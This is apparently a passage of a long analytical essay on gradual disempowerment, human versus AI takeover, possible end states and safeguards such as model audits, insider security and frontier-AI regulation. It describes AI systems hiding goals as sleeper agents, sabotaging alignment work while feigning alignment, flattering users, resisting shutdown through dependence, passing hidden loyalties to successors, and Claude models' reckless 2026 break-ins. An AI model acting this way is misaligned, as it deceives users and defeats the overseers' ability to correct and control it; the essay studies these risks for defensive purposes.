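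Kulveit does not believe that a few dozen people control these institutions now. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. He expects an institution's AI systems to be aligned to the institution, and he sees two possibilities for the US government. Its AI systems might serve the government as a whole, in which case no human would have real power over them and officials would rubber-stamp their proposals. Or the systems might serve the president personally, which would turn the republic into a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

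Davidson asks how the first possibility could come about. Someone has to set the systems' goals, and officials who saw that they were losing power could change those goals. A system that truly served the state would also presumably pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

Duvenaud describes how the people in charge might lose power without anyone plotting it. A government starts using an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its constitution, the written principles that guide it, to put world peace first, while others want to put domestic interests first, and the result is a muddled mix. Factions then compete to edit the text. The government fails to cooperate with other countries, and the system settles on the growth of "some particular power structure", with everyone else permanently marginalised. The first half of this story is easy to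 believe, since ministries already quarrel over written priorities. The ending leaves it unclear whether leaders lose power, because a power structure may still have people at the top giving orders.

Good advice is also useless to a leader who ignores it, and leaders today often choose bad advisers. Steve Byrnes calls the general problem the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. A leader who prefers not to question a cherished belief may get an AI adviser that leaves it unchallenged. Byrnes does not commit to this view, and he also gives the optimistic case, in which people who dislike bad outcomes ask AI what is going to happen and what they can do about it.

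Davidson concedes that advisers might fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been, but he finds it harder to believe that they would fail to warn people who were about to die. His objection is therefore stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

Some leaders might understand the danger and accept it. One of the paper's authors imagined a leader who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over and act without constraint. Each leader who took this deal would put pressure on the others to do the same, because a leader who lost out in the short term would have no long-term position to protect. Davidson thought this scenario required misaligned AI, since a leader could otherwise leave power to a system that represented their interests. The author disagreed and said that some choices force people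 to give up long-term interests for short-term ones.

### What happened to the kings

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. The present king has no such say and can't spend the money, though the office still collects taxes in his name. Similarly, a future president might still sign every law without making any of the decisions.

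Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The American colonies broke away after a revolt over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a few violent takeovers followed by the surrender of other countries, which resembles AI takeover much more than gradual disempowerment.

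Violence does not fully explain how English monarchs lost power. Greif and Rubin, in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, trace a change in how England made laws to the Tudor period, before the civil war. The royal veto also fell out of use without violence. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708, and no statute has ever abolished the power. A third participant pointed out that medieval kings had also been weaker than they claimed, because they depended on landowners and nobles who could remove them.

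The kings lost their power to ministers and members of Parliament, who wanted it and would refuse to give it back if a modern king asked. An obedient AI system would not refuse. The monarchy is good evidence that someone can keep an office and lose its power, but poor evidence that this can happen when no person or AI system is trying to take the power away.

### Off switches that nobody can afford to use

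A leader whose AI obeys could presumably switch it off. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose power even if developers can build powerful AI that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent shutdown. The post summarises an early draft written under the mentorship of Kulveit, Duvenaud and two others.

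On some of the routes, the people who hold the switch give it up. They might become attached to AI systems, decide that these systems have moral rights, or believe that AI would govern better. A dictator might trust an AI system more than any human successor. A company's board members might remove the switch because each fears that the others, or a hacker, would use it at the wrong moment.

On other routes, people can still shut AI systems down, but doing so becomes harder. Legislators could give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Society could also come to depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be catastrophic.

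Competition could also weaken the control of the people in charge. Suppose two shipping companies each let AI set their prices and routes. If one company's board switched its system off for a month to correct it, the company would lose its customers to the other. Both boards would still have the right to intervene, but they would be afraid to use it.

Davidson's objection still applies to some of these routes. A few work only if a small group first gains power and then gives it away. Others reintroduce misaligned AI. For example, AI systems that are indifferent to shutdown may still have goals that happen to interfere with it. The systems that interfere most would survive longest, and over many generations this could produce systems that nobody can stop. The route through competition requires neither a handover nor misaligned AI, but GideonF does not count it as permanent as long as people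 might one day agree to shut the systems down together.

### Whether a few leaders could agree

Davidson thinks such an agreement would be fairly easy because few people would have to take part and AI could help them negotiate. They would also face the same choice many times, as in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be stable because anyone who breaks the agreement can expect the others to retaliate. GideonF's draft discusses the less hopeful view that leaders face the choice only once. Each leader would want all the others to hold back while their own AI-run organisations win, and would use their own switch only afterwards.

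An invented example shows how much depends on this. Two leaders each gain 3 points a round if both restrain their AI systems. If one races ahead alone, that leader gains 5. If both race, each gains 1. After one of them has raced, they never trust each other again. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, each leader can expect:

- from restraint, 3 / (1 − *p*)
- from racing now, 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

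| Chance of another round | Points from restraint | Points from racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 | Restraint |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 20% | 3.75 | 5.25 | Racing |

Restraint benefits a country when it will more likely than not have to deal with its rival again. This is true in trade disputes, since countries expect to keep trading. An AI lead that let one side win outright would make future dealings less likely, so that side would have less reason to fear retaliation.

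Davidson lists several other obstacles when arguing against his own view. There might be about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of senior people instead of dozens. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep a promise, and the second country would refuse for fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets. Leaders who expected to live comfortably anyway would have little selfish reason to make concessions. One of the paper's authors added that even willing partners have no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating.

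For Duvenaud, the question is whether such coordination problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement humans had missed. Or they might compete to make threats they could not withdraw, and the side with the weaker diplomat might reject a complicated deal because it suspected a trick. He is unsure which is more likely. He thinks people might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

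Davidson gives two more answers in case negotiations fail. First, leaders could stay in a bunker while their AI systems fight for wealth and territory, then come out and control whatever the systems have won. That would protect very few people, and only if their side did not lose everything. Second, slow change gives people time to study the problem and respond with AI's help, whereas a coup or a takeover may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices it. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

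Roger wants a story, even a caricature, in which plausible steps leave AI systems with power and with values that no human shares. He asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. One of the paper's authors replied that the slow process matters partly because it raises the risk of an AI takeover, as races between developers do. Roger's argument also assumes that there will be no global war and that AI systems will not receive strong rights too early. That author expected the assumption about rights to fail first. If it did, AI-run companies could own property without any human shareholders, which would supply a step missing from the economic argument.

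### Whether AI could stay half-aligned

The thesis is most distinctive if AI is neither hostile nor fully trustworthy. Hostile AI would seize power, as in the usual takeover story, and very well aligned AI would help people keep theirs. Davidson doubts that anything in between would last, because people would set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each doing over 200 years of human thinking in two years. If the systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress. If they made none, they might be sabotaging the work while pretending to be aligned, which would mean they were seeking power.

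Davidson allows for a third possibility, that AI systems might care only about the rewards for each task and so not want to solve alignment or to prevent others from solving it. He thinks people would probably notice, because such systems would not try to stop them from checking the work more carefully. But he grants that the problem might persist anyway.

The Claude models behind the 2026 break-ins were in something like this middle state, since they were reckless but showed no sign of seeking power. Newer models have done better in tests, but that is little evidence of how quickly superintelligent AI would remove such faults, or whether it would try.

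The problem could persist for two reasons. Davidson himself suggests that alignment might become harder as AI grows more intelligent and does more complicated work. Companies might also know how to align their systems and still not do it. One of the paper's authors expects safer AI to perform much worse, so that competition stops companies from using a solution they already have. Safety checks also take time, and a company that skips them can release its product first.

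Davidson's best version of the thesis combines several of these problems. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI products that subtly flatter their users and serve them less and less well. People who rely on these products come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own preferences, even when it produces nothing they value. Truthful AI loses customers because it tells them what they are giving up. A sensible minority invests carefully but owns a shrinking part of the economy. Eventually, people can compete only by using superintelligent systems that return less than 1% of the value to them and divert the rest to the systems' own ends.

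Davidson finds this story coherent but unlikely, mainly because it requires such a large cultural change. He finds it less convincing still if AI is fully aligned, and companies and governments could have truthful AI but prefer flattering AI and delude themselves about what they are using. He objects that AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, that this honesty may carry over to other subjects, and that a company's own employees would want the truth.

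### Where the two sides disagree

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit roughly means AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks everyone could still lose power to such AI. If "aligned" instead means that AI carries out what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that convincing versions of his thesis need misalignment or end in rule by a few. They also disagree about the risk itself, since Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense.

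Greenblatt's condition is also fairly weak, since it requires only that each system follow its designers' intentions with little overhead. Duvenaud called Greenblatt's objection an obvious one that the paper had not directly addressed. He answered that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not be able to stop competition that harms everyone.

They also disagree about whom the AI would serve. For a government, the possibilities look like this:

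| The government's AI systems serve | Who would have real power |
|---|---|
| The president personally | The president, while most people lose influence |
| The government as an institution | Perhaps nobody, according to Kulveit; according to Davidson, the officials who can change the systems' goals |

Davidson suggests that giving every citizen an AI system to represent their political interests could solve many oversight problems. That would spread power more widely than in either row of the table, if governments allowed it and Duvenaud is wrong about competition.

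The strength of competition matters most if people have to give something up to stay in charge. One supporter of the thesis imagined two teams of humans and AI. The first tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the second does the same but insists that its humans remain in control. The supporter expected the first team to win and its humans to lose power. A critic replied that the second team's AI could compete in exactly the same way as the first's and let the humans decide later how to use what it had won. In that case, if the AI is aligned, the humans give up almost nothing by staying in charge.

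The careful team loses time if it must first make its AI trustworthy. In the critic's example, the team starts between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on alignment. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one in three. If the alignment work succeeds half the time, the team wins with trustworthy AI in one case in six. It would have won half the time if it had needed no delay.

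That loss is large, but it happens only once. Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about people who care less than AI does about the distant future. If misaligned AI held 1% of the world's resources and spent all of it on gaining long-term influence, while people spent only a tenth of theirs, the AI would end up with roughly 10% of that influence and people would have the rest.

A yearly loss of relative strength would be far more dangerous than a one-time loss. If keeping humans in charge made a group's resources shrink by a tenth relative to its rivals' each year, it would have 90% of its original relative strength after one year but only 12% after 20. Davidson and Greenblatt's position is much easier to defend if the loss happens once, and Kulveit and Duvenaud's if it recurs. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, because no company or government has yet handed over enough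 to AI.

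## How the possible end states differ

If leaders and owners keep control, a few people rule through AI systems that obey them. If they lose it, power could pass to one or a few AI systems, to very many, or to institutions that keep running with no one in control. The table applies Bales's three senses of disempowerment to each of these end states: domination (living under illegitimate power), incapacitation (losing the capacity to build a good life) and disenfranchisement (humanity losing its influence over civilisation).

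| End state | Who decides | Which senses apply | How people might live | Possible ways back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group rules through obedient AI | The group | Domination of everyone else; incapacitation if the rulers are cruel or careless; no disenfranchisement | From terror to great comfort | The rulers change their minds, fall out or lose a war |
| One AI system or a few rule | The AI systems | Disenfranchisement; domination if they control people; incapacitation if they take what people need | From extinction to a comfortable life without a say | The systems give power back, or people defeat them |
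| Many AI actors, no human influence | No single actor | Disenfranchisement; the other two depend on how the systems behave | From being crowded out to living on a small protected share | People ally with some systems against others |
| Institutions that nobody steers | People on paper, nobody in practice | Disenfranchisement; perhaps incapacitation; domination is debatable | From excellent services to harsh control | People use the formal powers they still have |

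Daily life could vary as much within each end state as between them. 80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do. But AI might create so much wealth that a human ruling group could let most people live better than the richest do today. Rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, though they could still do it out of spite or fanaticism.

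Under AI rule, how AI systems would treat people depends largely on how capable the systems are. According to Bales, an AI system might want to control people to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. A weak system could not control people, while an extremely capable one would gain little from their work and face little threat from them. Domination is therefore most likely in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, though Bales is unsure whether that zone exists. Even there, a system might do better by trading with people than by using force, because people would fight back. A system far above the zone could still incapacitate people by taking the land and energy they need, without giving them orders.

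In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. The largest danger in his estimate is rapid industrial growth, which might boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a motive is about 85% likely. A commenter put the likelihood at no more than 10–15%, which shows how little evidence supports these figures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also describes a future in which people survive but get only a tiny share of the resources in space.

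If many AI systems held power, they could cause harm together even if each took only a little. Bales compares them to locusts, which can strip an area even though each eats very little. But people might find allies among competing systems, which they could not do under a single AI ruler.

In one possible end state, nobody steers the institutions that govern people. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that pursue their own survival and power, with decisions "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". Suppose a pensioner's payments stop. The clerk cannot restart them, the minister signs whatever the system recommends, and the supplier says the software is working correctly. The pensioner is powerless, but it is hard to say who has power over them. Whether this is domination depends on whether an institution can hold power that no person or AI system inside it holds.

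### The dictator who keeps humanity in charge

Suppose a ruler governs the whole world through obedient AI and decides alone what people may read and where they may live. The ruler then dies in secret, and the AI systems continue the same policies but now pursue a goal of their own. Nobody outside the palace notices any change, and ordinary people have no more say than they had before, which was none. Yet on Bales's definition, humanity has lost its influence, because Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence.

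The two end states can look identical to an ordinary citizen and still differ for humanity as a whole. The resemblance may not last, because a human ruler might relent or start a war over an insult, while an AI system with no use for people might turn farmland into data centres.

The difference for the species can also be very small. Bales notes that people could leave a plan for AI systems to carry out after humanity is gone, and that humanity would then still, in a sense, direct civilisation. By the same reasoning, if the AI systems had kept following the dead ruler's instructions, humanity might have kept its influence for a thousand years without any living person having a say. Bales also does not count AI systems' influence on civilisation as disenfranchisement when it comes from shaping what people believe and want, though he thinks this raises similar issues. A dictator's decisions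 could therefore still count as human influence even if the dictator got every opinion from an AI adviser.

Writers who emphasise what the routes have in common tend to judge the outcome by how it affects ordinary citizens. 80,000 Hours worries that the "vast majority of people" would have no meaningful say, which would be true under human or AI rulers. Kulveit and Davidson, in their debate about gradual disempowerment, both judge the outcome by what happens to humanity as a species. They disagree about whether presidents and shareholders would lose power too, but this makes little difference to someone who has no influence either way. Sienicki and Sienicki also define permanent disempowerment as something that happens to humanity, but they leave open how influence is distributed among people, so their definition doesn't settle whether rule by a human dictator would count.

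Neither view shows which outcome is worse. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a society losing democratic control. If the last human with any influence is a tyrant, people might be better off if the tyrant lost it.

### Whether a human victor would be better than an AI one

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson questions the common assumption that a human dictator would be better than a misaligned AI system. He first compares AI systems with a randomly chosen person, and expects the AI systems to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and selfishness still often benefits people. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

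But he is much less certain about AI values than about human ones. Most people want familiar things such as love, friendship and games, whereas an AI system might want something people would consider worthless. The possible values of AI systems therefore vary more in how good they are, with a better average but perhaps a worse worst case.

This matters because the winner of a takeover would not be typical. Seizing power is evidence about the winner's character. The invented scores below illustrate this. Each score shows how good the future would be with that person or system in charge, and a negative score means that the future would be worse than no future at all.

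| Score | People (out of 100) | AI systems (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average of all 100** | **5.0** | **6.4** |
| **Average of those below 2** | **1** | **−5** |

The AI systems are better on average. But if only humans and AI systems scoring below 2 would seize power, a human who seizes power scores 1 and an AI system that does so scores −5.

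Davidson makes this point with a graph, then corrects it. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their respect for the law, property and other people's freedom. An AI system with excellent goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad. If 10 of the AI systems that score 9 would also seize power, the 20 possible AI victors would average 2, slightly better than the human victors.

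He suspects that the selection could strongly favor bad traits in people. Those who would seize the world for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some may be sadistic or vengeful. If one of the 10 possible human victors scored −20 instead of 1, the human average would fall to −1.1. The comparison therefore depends heavily on rare extreme cases, which are the hardest to estimate.

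Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his own argument. A dictator with total security and unlimited wealth might behave better because he would have less to gain from hurting people. AI rulers would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes, but a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid them too. Davidson's largest concern is that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward speed and success. A system trained mainly this way might fill the future with activity that has little value to anyone. The Claude models' reckless break-ins of 2026 fit this concern better than his description of the AI systems of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical". Forethought labels the essay a rough research note, and Davidson says only that he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad".

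Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether good behaviour in training shows what a system would do once nobody could stop it. Several thought it showed little. One compared Claude to an alien that has learned to be nice because people would otherwise kill it. Another replied that a system that plays a kind character in every relevant situation is kind. But ruling the world is unlike anything in a system's training, so its behaviour elsewhere may be a poor guide to how it would rule.

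The researcher evhub thought Davidson's argument holds if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. This is a serious problem for the argument, because an AI takeover would itself suggest that alignment was hard. Davidson replied that difficulty clearly affects how likely a takeover is, but asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. evhub thought it does, since the same training failures could make a system more likely to seize power and give it worse values.

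Others argued that AI is much more likely than humans to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everybody dead. They said that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. An opponent answered that no human has ever had absolute power, and that Hitler might have killed over 95% of humanity and replaced them with AI if he had not needed anyone's cooperation. The reply was that even then the survivors' world could one day improve, which would be impossible after extinction.

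William MacAskill separates the value of a future from human survival in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long term must judge that civilisation worse than a human one, much as someone might judge Chinese world dominance worse than American. Davidson's comparison is largely a judgement of this kind about long-term value. Even if Davidson is right about the long term, people alive during an AI takeover could have more to fear than people alive during a coup.

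### What has ended dictatorships, and what AI would leave

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as lost influence with no realistic way to restore it. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent therefore has to explain why recovery is unrealistic, not just show that it hasn't happened for a long time. Two dictatorships could give their citizens equally little influence today but have very different futures if one relies on an ageing ruler and a human army and the other relies on AI.

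| What ended or softened the dictatorship | Example | What might remain under AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Stalin died in 1953, and his successors soon freed over a million prisoners | Little, if the ruler stops ageing or AI keeps enforcing the ruler's wishes |
| Succession | Franco's chosen heir, King Juan Carlos, helped turn Spain into a democracy | An heir's freedom to change course, if the AI obeys heirs |
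| Defection | Portuguese army officers overthrew their government in 1974 | The few people who maintain the AI, and any secret loyalties in it |
| Defeat | Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979 | Rival states, unless one power rules the world |

MacAskill explains how a ruler could close several of these ways at once. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, or to train an AI system to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could instead write a constitution and give an AI system the goal of enforcing it. It would store copies of the original system in several places and reload them periodically to check that later versions had kept the same goal. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

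Such a regime might not need to watch its citizens if its rulers could design the preferences of future generations so that people supported the government. Ordinary citizens would then see nothing to object to, so asking them how they see their society would no longer reveal much about who has power.

The rulers could still reform the system themselves. MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term partly because a ruler who could change course but never will is not really trapped. He also thinks people may learn to alter their own minds precisely enough for a zealot to make a belief impossible to abandon. A ruler who did this could no longer have a change of heart and reform the system.

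All of this requires AI that stays reliably obedient for a very long time. If it did not, the dictatorship might end, but power could pass to the AI instead of returning to the public. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not literally last forever. That would make little difference to the people who lived under it before then.

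Each end state without human rulers blocks different ways for people to regain control. An AI ruler would not die of old age, and it would have no human officers to desert it. Where many AI systems hold power, there is no single ruler to overthrow, and defeating one system might only strengthen its rivals. Institutions that nobody steers would at first be the easiest to regain control of, because people would still hold the offices and could agree to use their powers. Regaining control would become unrealistic once nobody could run essential services without the AI, or once the institutions could block any attempt to change them.

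Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems far more capable than people, with goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. Weaker systems might acquire great wealth and still leave people able to bargain, retaliate or find allies. For instance, if people kept sufficiently destructive weapons, even selfish AI systems might decide that Earth was not worth fighting over.

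A human dictatorship could become very hard to overthrow with much less capable AI than an AI takeover would require. The AI would only have to do the work of the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse an order, not outwit all of humanity. It also would not need to seek power for itself, because the ruler would already want it.

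## Safeguards against both routes, and where they conflict

Some safeguards work against both routes, as all of them should if the routes had the same causes. Others reduce one danger by giving a government or a company power that makes the other danger worse. For example, training AI to obey its operators makes an AI takeover less likely, but a dictator would also want obedient AI.

### Four measures that help against both

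Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards to AI developers and governments in their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. At least four of these safeguards could also help people keep control of misaligned AI.

| Measure | Against a small group of people | Against misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Inspectors may find a disposition to serve one executive or official | The same tests may find a goal that arose by accident in training |
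| Openness about capabilities | Outsiders learn of a company's lead before its leaders can exploit it | Regulators learn that a model is dangerous before many people depend on it |
| Security against insiders | An executive cannot secretly copy a model or alter its training | An AI agent working inside the company faces the same barriers |
| Several independent suppliers | No single supplier can turn all of a government's AI against it | A fault in one model does not affect every system |

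Audits are somewhat better at detecting loyalties that people secretly build into an AI than goals it acquires by accident. A person who builds in a secret loyalty may leave traces in the training data or code, but inspectors have to find an accidental goal by testing the model itself. This is difficult because models can hide their aims until they can act on them, as researchers have demonstrated by building "sleeper agents". Inspectors also have to check the AI systems that help to train other systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive orders an AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches the army.

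Forethought's paper recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives. For example, a company could require two people from separate teams to approve every change to a training run. Neither a chief executive nor an AI agent using an engineer's account could then make a change alone. The rule would lose most of its value if both approvers let AI do their checking. Tight security can also make it harder for an employee to show outsiders what the executives are doing, which is one reason to combine it with openness.

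Openness can also reduce safety, since a company that learns it is three months behind its rivals may skip safety tests to catch up. Governments can limit this risk by having companies report the most sensitive facts only to inspectors.

The case for several suppliers depends on how much damage one flawed system can do. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of delivering a system with a hidden flaw, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that all the systems are flawed is 0.1³, or 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10% to 27%. Three suppliers are therefore safer than one if sound systems can contain flawed ones, and more dangerous if one flawed system is enough for a catastrophe. If all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model affects all of them.

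A government with several suppliers can also more easily replace one that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI showed.

The Forethought paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power, but argues that one person cannot remove all of them and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to accept the safeguards now, while nobody knows who will end up with the strongest AI.

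### Merging AI projects under one authority

Competing developers have a reason to hurry. A single national project could delay a model by a month without losing customers to a domestic rival. It could also bring the best safety researchers together and guard one set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, instead of five.

But Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that a coup is significantly more likely if only one project builds the most advanced AI, because nobody else would have systems strong enough to resist it. It advises governments to centralise development only if necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any central project coup-proof. This could mean giving the legislature its own technical experts, sharing the strongest models with several independent bodies, and ensuring that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

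A merger would reduce the danger of losing control only to the extent that haste causes that danger. If alignment is very hard even without haste, a single project could make the same mistake in every system it builds, with no competitor using a different method. The merged project would also still be racing against other countries.

### A government that can stop training

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier models, the most capable ones. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, it would have five parts:

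- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A model much stronger than earlier ones could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
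- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The proposal mainly targets loss of control and misuse such as biological weapons. Amodei's list of what the tests should cover does not name secret loyalties or coups, although it includes "other key national security risks". The evaluators could help against both routes, because someone with an employee's access might notice an executive's private project as well as a misbehaving model.

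The waiting period could also help against both routes. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, at most about four such steps would fit into a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would allow about 26. Limiting these steps would give people time to test each model and make it harder for one company to gain an overwhelming lead. But a company that secretly broke the rule could gain that lead more easily, because its rivals would be waiting.

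The safeguards against the two dangers conflict most clearly over the power to block training. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, since a single company that defects could endanger the public. But a president could use the same power to stop a company that refuses surveillance work and let a more loyal competitor continue. This is a realistic worry for Anthropic in particular, because a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism.

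Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process takes time, which people may not have if a model is already escaping their control. A law could allow an emergency order that expires after two weeks unless a court confirms it. The expiry rule would help against a president who occasionally abuses the power, but not against one who ignores the courts.

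Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He would combine domestic rules with tighter limits on China's access to chips, data centres and model weights. Those limits would make a foreign autocracy less likely to take the lead, but they would also increase the power of the American government and American companies.

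Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Its rivals do not have to wait and could use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small, customised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

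Suppose a mandatory review costs $5 million. It would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $5 million one. A law covering both could drive out small developers and leave fewer people in control of AI, increasing the danger of rule by a few. If the law covered only the most expensive models, as Amodei's focus on frontier AI suggests, Sacks's objection would be much weaker. But exempting small models would leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

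Some critics want AI regulation but distrust the companies proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but also points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

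Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. He says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. It is more useful to ask who would set the thresholds and license the testers. If former employees of the leading companies did most of that work, the law could strengthen those companies even if Amodei's motives were sincere.

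Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful. She thinks the midterm results showed Republicans that doing nothing about AI can hurt them politically, so some may now support a safety law.

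### Limits that companies agree among themselves

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power but that superintelligence also requires limits. Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

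OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If *p* is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words. If *p* is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2, so a lower score means better prediction. Two models could predict text equally well but still differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer.

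Even a perfect measure would mainly address loss of control, because AI that could replace a dictator's soldiers, police and officials might fall well below any limit on superintelligence. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't. Until someone outside the companies can check compliance, the agreement would leave much of the power with the companies it is supposed to restrain.

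Such agreements may also be illegal. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Amodei had called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could catch up, and the leaders of the other three companies agreed the same day. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money.

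The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "spin out of human control" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. He and Amodei therefore fear the same outcome but disagree about who can safely prevent it.

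Antitrust law protects the public from a few companies acting together. If it prevents them from slowing down together, a cautious company has to slow down alone and fall behind the others. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Such a waiver could let companies share test results and warn one another about dangerous behaviour without letting them agree on prices or release dates. It would not be enough if safety required them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

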